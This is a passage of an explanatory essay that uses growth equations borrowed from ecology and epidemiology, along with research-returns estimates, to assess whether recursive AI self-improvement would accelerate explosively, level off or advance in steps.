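# Saturating feedback models as a test of recursive self-improvement forecasts

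## Three ways a self-feeding process can grow

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which more capable AI systems speed up the development of better ones. An AI model that helps its developers write code, run experiments or devise training methods shortens the time to its successor, which may shorten the next interval further. Some forecasters expect growth to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. Others expect an S-shaped rise to a plateau, or a staircase of separate advances.

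Part of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement comes from different uses of the term. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use it for any feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or for AI development without people. The broad sense is more useful because it leaves the strength of the feedback to be measured.

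### Good's argument and the present loop

The classic forecast comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but his argument doesn't depend on that date.

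Most of Good's argument is hard to fault because it follows almost from the definition, but the last step is doubtful. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the first improvement is worth one unit, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, yet the total gain never reaches two units. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) makes the same objection to Good, arguing that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if a scarce input limits the process. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already recast Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates, asking what return a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

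A weak form of the loop already exists, with people still doing part of the work. At the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the codebase, and engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to an essay by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark cited in Fortune (2026). Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, though they failed three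 quarters of the complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

None of these numbers measures the speed of progress. Writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such counts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and in their headline they put the intelligence explosion in the same year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes these two forecasts, since AI could soon take over all of AI research and the research could still fail to accelerate afterwards. The second forecast concerns the shape of a curve, which some simple mathematics can help us understand.

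### The equations

Growth can be measured in two ways. Absolute growth is the amount added per year, and the percentage growth rate is that amount divided by what is already there. A village of 1,000 that gains 50 people in a year and a city of a million that gains 50,000 both grow by 5%. The three kinds of growth differ in what happens to the percentage rate as the total gets bigger.

If the percentage rate stays the same, growth is exponential. Write x for the size of the growing thing, dx/dt for its absolute growth at a given moment, and k for a constant:

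dx/dt = kx

Twice as much x brings twice as much growth. Starting from x₀, x reaches x₀e^(kt) after time t, and it doubles every 0.69/k years for as long as the equation holds. This is feedback, since x produces more x, but the percentage growth rate stays constant. Exponential growth is therefore the dividing line between processes whose percentage growth rate rises and those whose rate falls.

Now let the feedback be stronger, so that growth depends on the square of x:

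dx/dt = kx²

The percentage rate is now kx, which rises as x rises, so growth is hyperbolic. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀), when the denominator reaches zero. This happens in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing hyperbolic growth for self-improving AI, in 1985. Hyperbolic growth is the mathematical root of the word "singularity", although they note that people now use the word for any very fast takeoff.

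Growth is explosive if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if the model also reaches infinity at a finite date. An economy that grew by 3% one year, 4% the next, and one percentage point faster each year after that would be growing explosively, but its output would be finite in every year. No physical quantity reaches infinity, so the singular date is best read as an upper limit on how long the equation can hold.

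The logistic equation has the stopping built in:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity, and the bracket is the share of it still unused. When x is small, the bracket is nearly 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. As x approaches K, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops. The percentage growth rate falls linearly as x rises, but absolute growth keeps increasing until x reaches half the ceiling. Absolute growth is fastest at that point, which is the inflection point in the middle of the S.

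To compare them, suppose all three start at 1 with k = 0.1, so each initially grows at about 10% a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 7.39 | (infinite at year 10) | 6.95 |
| 46 | 99.5 | | 50.1 |
| 80 | 2,981 | | 96.8 |

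After five years the exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 1%. After eighty they differ by a factor of about thirty.

Step-wise growth is a series of logistic curves, each produced by a method that works well until it nears its limit and another replaces it. For example, propeller aircraft approached a top speed, and then jets raised it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) allows for this pattern in its model of AI research. Progress within one research paradigm gets harder as its limit approaches, but a major scientific or architectural advance can raise the limit. Over a long enough period, step-wise growth can look like any of the other curves. If the steps come at even intervals and each multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, growth is close to exponential. If they come faster and faster, growth looks explosive. If no further step comes, growth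 levels off as the last logistic curve reaches its ceiling.

### What each regime would mean

The kind of growth a feedback process produces, called its regime, matters mainly because it affects how much warning people get. Explosive growth gives little warning. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes five years, and all later doublings happen within the next five. A government that needs three years to pass a law could see nothing alarming for most of those ten years and then have too little time left to pass it.

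How reassuring logistic growth is depends entirely on its ceiling, which the equation does not determine. The process could level off at twice its present size, which would be a mild change, or at a thousand times its present size, which would be revolutionary. The middle of the curve would not feel like a slowdown, because absolute gains are largest at the inflection point, even though the percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its early value.

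Even if AI models never became more capable than today's best, falling costs would still bring a good deal of change. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Hobbyists could then afford work that only a handful of companies can afford now.

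When growth comes in steps, it is hard to tell whether a flat stretch is the end of growth or a pause before the next method. People who took the first flat year for a permanent ceiling would be unprepared for the next rise.

### Two yardsticks for AI capability

The equations need an x, and AI capability has no natural unit. Two measures have come to stand in for one.

The time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. AI models then try each task several times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and uses it to find the length at which a model succeeds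 half the time. (This curve is also logistic, but it compares tasks of different lengths at one moment and doesn't describe growth over time.) According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The figure does not measure how long an AI can work on its own, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Performance also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

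METR usually plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 4 to 8 minutes takes up as much height as the step from 4 to 8 hours, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. But equal multiples need not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

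The second yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, tends to become useless within one to three years because the best models all come close to full marks. To get around this, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Where the same models have taken two tests, their scores show which test is harder, and a chain of such overlaps links old, easy tests to new, hard ones. A model earns a higher ECI by doing better on harder benchmarks.

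The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, a score of 150. Scores of 30 and 50 would have worked equally well, so GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a percentage growth rate of the ECI is meaningless. A model's score gives its expected result on each benchmark, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the ECI goes up. On such a curve, equal steps in ECI multiply the model's odds of success by roughly equal factors, so the index behaves more like a logarithm than a count.

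The regime a process appears to follow therefore depends on the scale used to measure it. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially when measured in minutes and linearly when measured in doublings. Some features, such as the existence of a ceiling or the date of a singularity, stay the same when the scale changes, but the percentage growth rate and the inflection point do not. For example, the logarithm of a logistic curve has no S shape. It is steepest at the start and flattens from there. Two people looking at the same models can therefore disagree about whether progress is accelerating, and both can be right on the scale they are using.

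### Why borrow from ecology and epidemiology

Population ecology and epidemiology have long studied positive feedback that runs into a limit. Rabbits produce more rabbits until the grass runs short, and infected people infect others until few remain who can still catch the disease. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation as a model of population in 1838. Both fields also have a long record of forecasts that were made while a curve was still climbing and whose outcomes are now known, whereas AI forecasting has hardly any such record.

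The comparison with ecology has limits. Ecologists can count a population and often survey its food supply, but nobody can yet list everything that AI progress consumes, and a new method may change the list. Some tools from biology still apply to AI research. Epidemiologists track the reproduction number, the number of new cases that one case causes, with 1 as the threshold between an outbreak that spreads and one that dies out. Burtsev defines a counterpart as the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. In Burtsev's model, the loop can pass its threshold before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can come from more money, computing power and researchers while the loop remains too weak to amplify anything.

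We therefore can't tell from a steep curve alone whether growth will explode, level off for good, or level off temporarily before rising again. Which observations, made while the curve is still rising, would distinguish these cases?

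## When the feedback is strong enough to explode

The exponential and hyperbolic equations differ only in the power of x: growth is proportional to x in one and to x² in the other. Economists often let the power take any value and write

dx/dt = kx^r

where r is the returns exponent. Doubling x multiplies absolute growth by 2^r. At r = 2 it quadruples, at r = 1 it doubles, and at r = 0.5 it rises by only 41%. The percentage growth rate is kx^(r−1), so it climbs with x when r is above 1 and declines when r is below 1.

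If x starts at 1 and r is anything other than 1, the solution is

x = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1−r))

If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), when x becomes infinite. If r is below 1, the bracket keeps growing, and so does x. The table shows how many years x takes to reach various sizes with k = 0.1, which makes x grow at about 10% a year at the start in every row.

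| r | Years to 10 | Years to 1,000 | Years to 1,000,000 | Infinite at year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 | 612 | 19,980 | never |
| 0.9 | 26 | 100 | 298 | never |
| 1 | 23 | 69 | 138 | never |
| 1.1 | 21 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 19.98 | 20 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.99 | just under 10 | 10 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. At r = 1.1, each takes 93% as long, so the doublings shorten slowly, but infinitely many still fit into 100 years. At r = 0.9, each takes 7% longer, and the total time grows without limit.

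With an exponent below 1, x still grows without limit. At r = 0.5, it grows roughly with the square of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. A plateau requires another term, like the bracket in the logistic equation. The table also begins to show how hard it is to estimate the exponent from data. The first tenfold increase takes 26 years with r = 0.9 and 21 years with r = 1.1, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. The gap is much larger for a millionfold increase, which takes 298 years with r = 0.9 and 75 years with r = 1.1.

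### Where the exponent comes from

So far r is just a number. To say anything about AI, we need to know what in the research process would make it large or small. The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is.

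The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two teams pursue the same idea. Doubling the number of researchers would double progress at λ = 1 but increase it by only 41% at λ = 0.5.

The positive exponent β reflects how much harder ideas get to find once the easy ones are gone. At β = 0.5, with a fixed number of researchers, doubling A raises dA/dt by 41%, so the percentage growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, falls by 29%.

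With a fixed research staff, then, technology can't even grow exponentially, let alone explode. Jones argued that it had grown steadily in the past because better technology supported a bigger population, which supplied more researchers. Data from ordinary industries are consistent with this account. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bloom, Jones and others of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress took ever more research effort.

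AI changes the equation because the researchers are now part of the technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lays out the derivation, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec anticipated decades ago. Let A be the computational efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power yields, and let C be the computing power devoted to research. If AI does all the research, the labour supply is

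L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so with computing power held fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β.

Doubling efficiency still uses up easy ideas, but it now also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the larger workforce outweighs the loss of easy ideas, and r is 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, the loss of easy ideas is the stronger effect, and r falls to 0.8. Human researchers never got this kind of boost, because better technology did not quickly add to their number.

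The derivation assumes that AI can do every part of the research as well as people can, which it can't yet. It also considers only gains in efficiency. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", since the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer, and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter. That seems right as long as the first assumption holds, but if some part of the research still needs people, L is no longer proportional to A, and r is lower than the formula gives.

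### Estimates of the returns

Researchers have had little success measuring λ and β separately, so they often estimate the ratio λ/β, which some confusingly also write as r. The ratio and the exponent 1 + λ − β both cross 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to test for an explosion. Their values generally differ, however. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give a ratio of 1.5 and an exponent of 1.2.

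The ratio is attractive because it can be calculated from only two growth rates. If efficiency has been growing at a constant percentage rate, the extra research effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Jones's equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple each year, the ratio is 1.

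Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined the history of software and AI algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that past progress does not make further progress easy enough for growth to accelerate by itself. Any explosion would have to come from the additional loop, in which better AI supplies more research labour.

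It is much less clear whether that loop is strong enough. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, present estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is hard to rule out, but warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

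Bad data produce these wide ranges. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected include yearly efficiency gains of 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest models and tenfold for the whole development process. Among the inputs, total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Combining the slowest efficiency growth with the fastest input growth gives a ratio of about 0.8, and the opposite combination gives 3.3, so the threshold lies inside the range. These figures cover different periods and don't all measure the same thing, but they are the evidence available.

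### Several loops at once

AI might speed up more than software research. It can also help design chips, and revenue from AI pays for more of them. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's 2026 working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* gives a general way to combine these feedback loops. Its main lesson is that several loops can explode together even if each would fizzle out alone.

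Suppose that doubling software quality multiplies the rate of software progress by 2^0.7 and the rate of chip progress by 2^0.4, and that doubling chip quality multiplies the rate of chip progress by 2^0.7 and the rate of software progress by 2^0.4. If only software improves, doubling its quality less than doubles its rate of progress, so percentage growth slows. If both double in quality, each one's rate of progress is multiplied by 2^(0.7+0.4), or 2^1.1, which is more than double, so percentage growth accelerates.

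The dominant eigenvalue of a square table of these exponents measures how strongly a network of any number of technologies amplifies itself. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue exceeds 1, and in the example it is 1.1. An estimate of r for software alone can therefore be below 1 even when the eigenvalue for the wider system is above 1. How much this matters in the near future depends on how fast the feedback loops run, since a loop through new factories or the wider economy takes far longer than one through code.

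Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach, and define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress along two paths: they change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which makes it a better researcher. Each effect is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along each path and adding the two results gives the total feedback. If this total is above 1, growth accelerates.

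They then estimate how close AI is to that threshold, measuring capability with the ECI. The calculation takes three steps:

1. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then requires a doubling of research effort to keep percentage growth from slowing.
2. Epoch AI's data imply that doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI by about 4.5 points.
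3. Those 4.5 points must therefore make AI useful enough to double research effort, which comes to roughly 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not conclusively shown that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback over this period was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

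I would not put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and if the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19%. The 15% threshold depends on efficiency tripling each year. With the tenfold estimate, it falls to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. Other errors make the feedback look too strong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion, because labour is only one of its inputs. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

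Growth could stop accelerating even after the feedback passes the threshold. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that procedure's computing needs to zero, training will still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than at others.

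### Explosive growth that stays finite

With the equation dx/dt = kx^r, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the equation. Let the speed of growth be any positive function of the current level, f(x). Climbing a small distance dx takes a time of dx/f(x), just as driving a short distance takes that distance divided by the car's speed. The time needed to climb from the starting level x₀ all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

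t* = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to infinity

If dx/dt = f(x) and x starts at x₀ > 0, then x reaches infinity in finite time when the integral of 1/f(x) from x₀ to infinity is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(x) = x², the integral is 1/x₀, so x reaches infinity at time 1/x₀. For f(x) = x, the integral is infinite, so x grows exponentially but stays finite at all times.

The function f(x) = x log x lies between these. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to log x, which rises forever, so growth is explosive. But the integral is still infinite, so x stays finite at every date. The logarithm of x grows exponentially, so x is an exponential of an exponential. With k = 0.1 and a starting value of 2.7, x reaches 15 after 10 years, about 1,600 after 20 and about 500 million after 30.

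Growth at a rate of x log x could happen in practice if x is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of x, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to the hyperbolic one because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow in these equations, since replacing x log x with x(log x)^1.01 brings the singularity back. Ord himself thinks the x log x case would matter little if feedback were continuous.

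### The time each round takes

Real feedback comes in rounds. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI development the steps can last months or years, because a model has to exist before it can help build its successor.

Growth that becomes infinite in finite time when improvement is continuous can stay finite when improvement arrives in yearly steps. Under dx/dt = x², with x starting at 1 and time measured in years, x becomes infinite after one year. If the improvement instead arrives once a year, each year's x is last year's x plus its square, which gives the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. Growth is still explosive, but x is only 2 after one year and remains finite after any number of years, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

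Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. By Ord's theorem, growth is singular exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Solomonoff's 1985 example meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed has doubled infinitely often.

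For growth to be singular, generation times must approach zero fast enough that their total is finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, a thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. The total grows without limit, so growth can't be singular. Shortening the nth generation to 1/n^1.01 years is enough to make the total finite.

Ord uses this to show how little the size of the gains matters to whether growth is singular. In one process, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies x by 2^x. In another, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n. Only the second is singular. But starting from 1, the first process produces a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second gains about 14 in 13 years and reaches its singularity after about a century. The singular process would be much better to live through, so whether growth is singular is a poor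 guide to how dangerous it is. Ord also notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

The theorem is more useful for drawing attention to generation time, which the continuous equations leave out. Feedback loops in AI take anywhere from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software around it, to decades, for a new generation of chip-making machines. Ord doubts that the loops that matter can get arbitrarily short. If their length has any minimum, singular growth is impossible, but growth could still be explosive for a long time.

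### What a measured exponent can show

Ord's most important result for forecasters is that, without strong assumptions about the form of f(x), measuring the returns to AI research can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. This would be true even if someone measured the returns perfectly for several years and found r = 1.3 throughout. The blow-up integral runs to infinity and any finite stretch contributes only a finite amount to it, so whether growth is singular depends on the part of f(x) that nobody has observed.

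The measured exponent can mislead in both directions. Suppose growth follows 0.1√x until x reaches 10, which takes 43 years, and then rises with the square of x. During those 43 years the measured exponent is 0.5 and the process seems to be fizzling out, but it becomes infinite 32 years later. Conversely, a process could follow the hyperbola with k = 0.1 until x reaches 1,000 and grow exponentially from there. It would never reach a singularity, though its growth rate would by then be 10,000% a year.

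AI research need not behave so abruptly, and Ord does count an exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it. He also suggests looking at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall. Even these checks may not help much near the threshold, because tiny differences in the feedback change the long-run outcome and measurements of AI capability are rough.

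A simpler reason to doubt forecasts of hyperbolic growth is that they assume a great deal. For x to grow a millionfold with r = 1.1, it must double about twenty times in a row, each time faster than the last. Each doubling uses up some of the easier ideas, and in most industries that has been enough to make progress harder. A few years of accelerating growth would be weak evidence that the acceleration will last through all twenty doublings.

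Ord replies on the modellers' behalf that they don't need hyperbolic growth to last forever, and he isn't sure anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Exponential growth is a good model of how bacteria first spread in a dish, even though the dish is finite. Similarly, a hyperbola could describe AI progress well over a large range of capabilities and fail only near some upper limit.

This answers the objection about infinity, but the forecaster still has to say how large the range is. In the table above, growth with r = 1.5 takes 14 years to reach ten times its starting level, compared with 23 years for exponential growth. If growth ended there, the explosion would bring the same gains nine years earlier. An exponent above 1 matters far more if the ceiling is high, since reaching a thousand times the starting level takes 19 years with r = 1.5 and 69 years with exponential growth.

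## What brings the growth to a stop

Ecologists and epidemiologists have included several causes of slowdown in their growth equations. The choice of cause matters to a forecaster because some limits slow growth early, while others are barely detectable until the curve is nearly flat.

### Crowding and depletion

Verhulst first wrote the logistic equation as a subtraction:

dx/dt = mx − nx²

Here m is the growth rate of an uncrowded population, and n measures how strongly its members limit one another's growth. The second term contains a square because the number of encounters between members rises with the square of the population. If the number of rabbits in a field doubles, each rabbit has twice as many rivals for the grass, so there are four times as many encounters in total. *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth* gives the same explanation for competition between tumour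 cells. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at x = m/n. With m = 0.1 and n = 0.001, the ceiling is 100.

Ecologists later replaced m/n with the single letter K. *Why not teach ecology using the simpler Verhulst form* credits the biologists Pearl and Gause with popularising this version and dates the name "carrying capacity" to after the Second World War. Using a single letter makes the ceiling look like a fixed property of the field. In Verhulst's version, doubling m while n stays the same doubles the ceiling to 200. Someone using K would more naturally leave it at 100 and expect the population to get there sooner. Arditi, Bersier and Rohr (2016), in *The perfect mixing paradox and the logistic equation*, found that the K version can lead to paradoxes in populations spread over two patches of habitat, and that Verhulst's avoids them. AI research has the same ambiguity. Better research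 tools might raise the level at which progress stops, or they might only help researchers reach the same level sooner.

A population can also stop growing because it has used up a resource. Brilhante, Gomes and Pestana assume in *Modeling Risk of Extreme Events in Generalized Verhulst Models* that each new individual consumes a fixed amount of a resource, so the amount left falls linearly as the population rises. If the percentage growth rate is proportional to the amount left, the result is the logistic equation. We therefore can't tell from a logistic curve whether the members of a population are interfering with each other or using up a resource. Ord allows for both possibilities in AI, where a system could run out of room for improvement or be held back by its own growing size and complexity.

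Verhulst had no strong reason to prefer the square. In 1838 he also tried a cube, a fourth power and a logarithm, found that they all gave similar results, and kept the simplest.

### Where the curve bends

The square puts the inflection point at exactly half the ceiling. Tsoularis (2001), in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*, criticises this as artificial and reviews several equations that relax it. One of them, which ecologists call the theta-logistic, adds an exponent θ:

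dx/dt = kx(1 − (x/K)^θ)

Absolute growth is fastest at x = K/(1+θ)^(1/θ). At θ = 1 this is the ordinary logistic. With a larger θ, the bracket stays near 1 until x is close to K, so the limit acts late. With a smaller θ it acts early. As θ approaches zero, the equation becomes the Gompertz curve, once k is rescaled:

dx/dt = kx ln(K/x)

Benjamin Gompertz devised the Gompertz function to describe how human mortality rises with age, according to *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics*. As a growth curve, it rises steeply at first, then approaches its limit slowly, because its percentage growth rate decays from the start.

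The table compares five curves that each start at 1% of their ceiling.

| Curve | Inflection point, as a share of the ceiling | Size when percentage growth has halved | Growth still to come at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 37% | 10% | tenfold |
| θ = 0.5 | 44% | 30% | 3.3-fold |
| Logistic (θ = 1) | 50% | 50% | twofold |
| θ = 2 | 58% | 71% | 1.4-fold |
| θ = 5 | 70% | 87% | 1.15-fold |

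When percentage growth has fallen by half, the process may still grow another tenfold, or it may be almost at its ceiling. With θ = 5, percentage growth at half the ceiling is still 97% of its early value, so a forecaster fitting an exponential would have no reason to suspect a limit.

Ecologists have trouble measuring θ even for animals they can count. *Evaluation of harvest and information needs for North American sea ducks* reports that θ is usually above 1 for slow-growing species, but its team found no estimate for any sea duck. They used a snow goose estimate of 2.05 as a guide and ran their calculations with θ at 1 and at 2. The value of θ affects how many ducks hunters can safely shoot. *Using the R package popharvest to assess the sustainability of offtake* warns that the form of the slowdown is typically the hardest of all such parameters to estimate. AI research has no comparable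 case from which to borrow a value.

### Growth that accelerates before it saturates

In the curves so far, percentage growth falls from the beginning. In some species it rises at first, because animals in a sparse population struggle to find mates or defend themselves. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. In its strong form, a population below a threshold density dies out. *Hidden Allee effect in photosynthetic organisms* describes growth above the threshold as speeding up with density until the ceiling starts to limit it.

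The weak form has no threshold. *Initial cell density encodes proliferative potential in cancer cell populations* models it by multiplying the logistic growth rate by a power of x. This amounts to taking the returns-exponent equation and adding a ceiling:

dx/dt = kx^r(1 − x/K)

If r is above 1, growth is explosive while x is small. Percentage growth peaks when x reaches (r − 1)/r of the ceiling, and absolute growth peaks later, at r/(r + 1). For r = 2, the peaks occur at one half and two thirds of the ceiling.

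If r = 2, k = 0.1 and x starts at 1, x would become infinite in year 10 without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, x is about 8 in year 9, and its percentage growth rate has risen from 10% a year to 75%. It passes 50 in year 10.3 and 99 in year 10.8. Someone who predicted in year 9 that growth would keep accelerating would be right for just over a year, and x would be within 1% of its ceiling in less than two years.

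When feedback is weaker, percentage growth peaks further below the ceiling. At r = 1.1, it peaks when x is only 9% of the ceiling, with an elevenfold increase still to come. If the returns exponent for AI research is only slightly above 1, as some of the estimates suggest, most of the climb to a ceiling could happen after percentage growth has peaked.

### Limits that act late

A limit that takes effect after a delay can let a population rise above its ceiling. Suppose animals breed once a year, according to how much room there is at the time:

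next year's x = x + kx(1 − x/K)

With K = 100 and k = 1, a population of 10 grows to 19, 34, 57, 81 and 97, and settles at 100. With k = 2.5, it goes from 10 to 33, 87, 115, 72, 122 and 54 and keeps swinging. The 87 animals have room for 13 more but produce 28, because the shortage affects their breeding only in the following year. At somewhat higher growth rates, the swings become chaotic. The ecologist Robert May popularised this result in a 1976 paper, according to ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023).

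Above k = 3, the population can collapse completely. At k = 3.5, a population of 60 jumps to 144, and the equation gives a negative number for the next year, which means extinction. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who taught Verhulst mathematics, had already described overshoot, writing that a population that passes its limit is "forcibly brought back by an excess of mortality", in the translation on Evolving Thoughts' *evolution quotes quetelet on populations*. If the animals eat the grass down to its roots during the overshoot, K falls, and the population may never return to its old size.

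AI capability seems unlikely to overshoot and then fall, because an algorithm remains available once it has been discovered. Spending on AI is more likely to overshoot, because companies order data centres well before they know what the computing power will earn. A crash in spending could slow research for years without making any existing model worse.

### How an epidemic ends

Someone has to choose K in the equations above. In the standard epidemic model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, the final level by contrast follows from how the disease spreads.

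Let s be the share of people who can still catch the disease and i the share who are infectious. Everyone else has recovered and is immune. An infectious person would infect c people a day if nobody were immune, and a fraction g of infectious people recover each day:

ds/dt = −csi

di/dt = csi − gi

An infectious person stays infectious for 1/g days on average and so infects c/g others at the start. This ratio, c/g, is the basic reproduction number, R₀. With c = 0.4 and g = 0.2, people are infectious for five days on average and R₀ is 2.

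As people become immune, more of an infectious person's contacts are with people who can't catch the disease, and the reproduction number falls to R₀s, where s is the share of the population still susceptible. The number of infectious people shrinks once R₀s is below 1, which happens when a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease. For R₀ = 2, that share is 50%.

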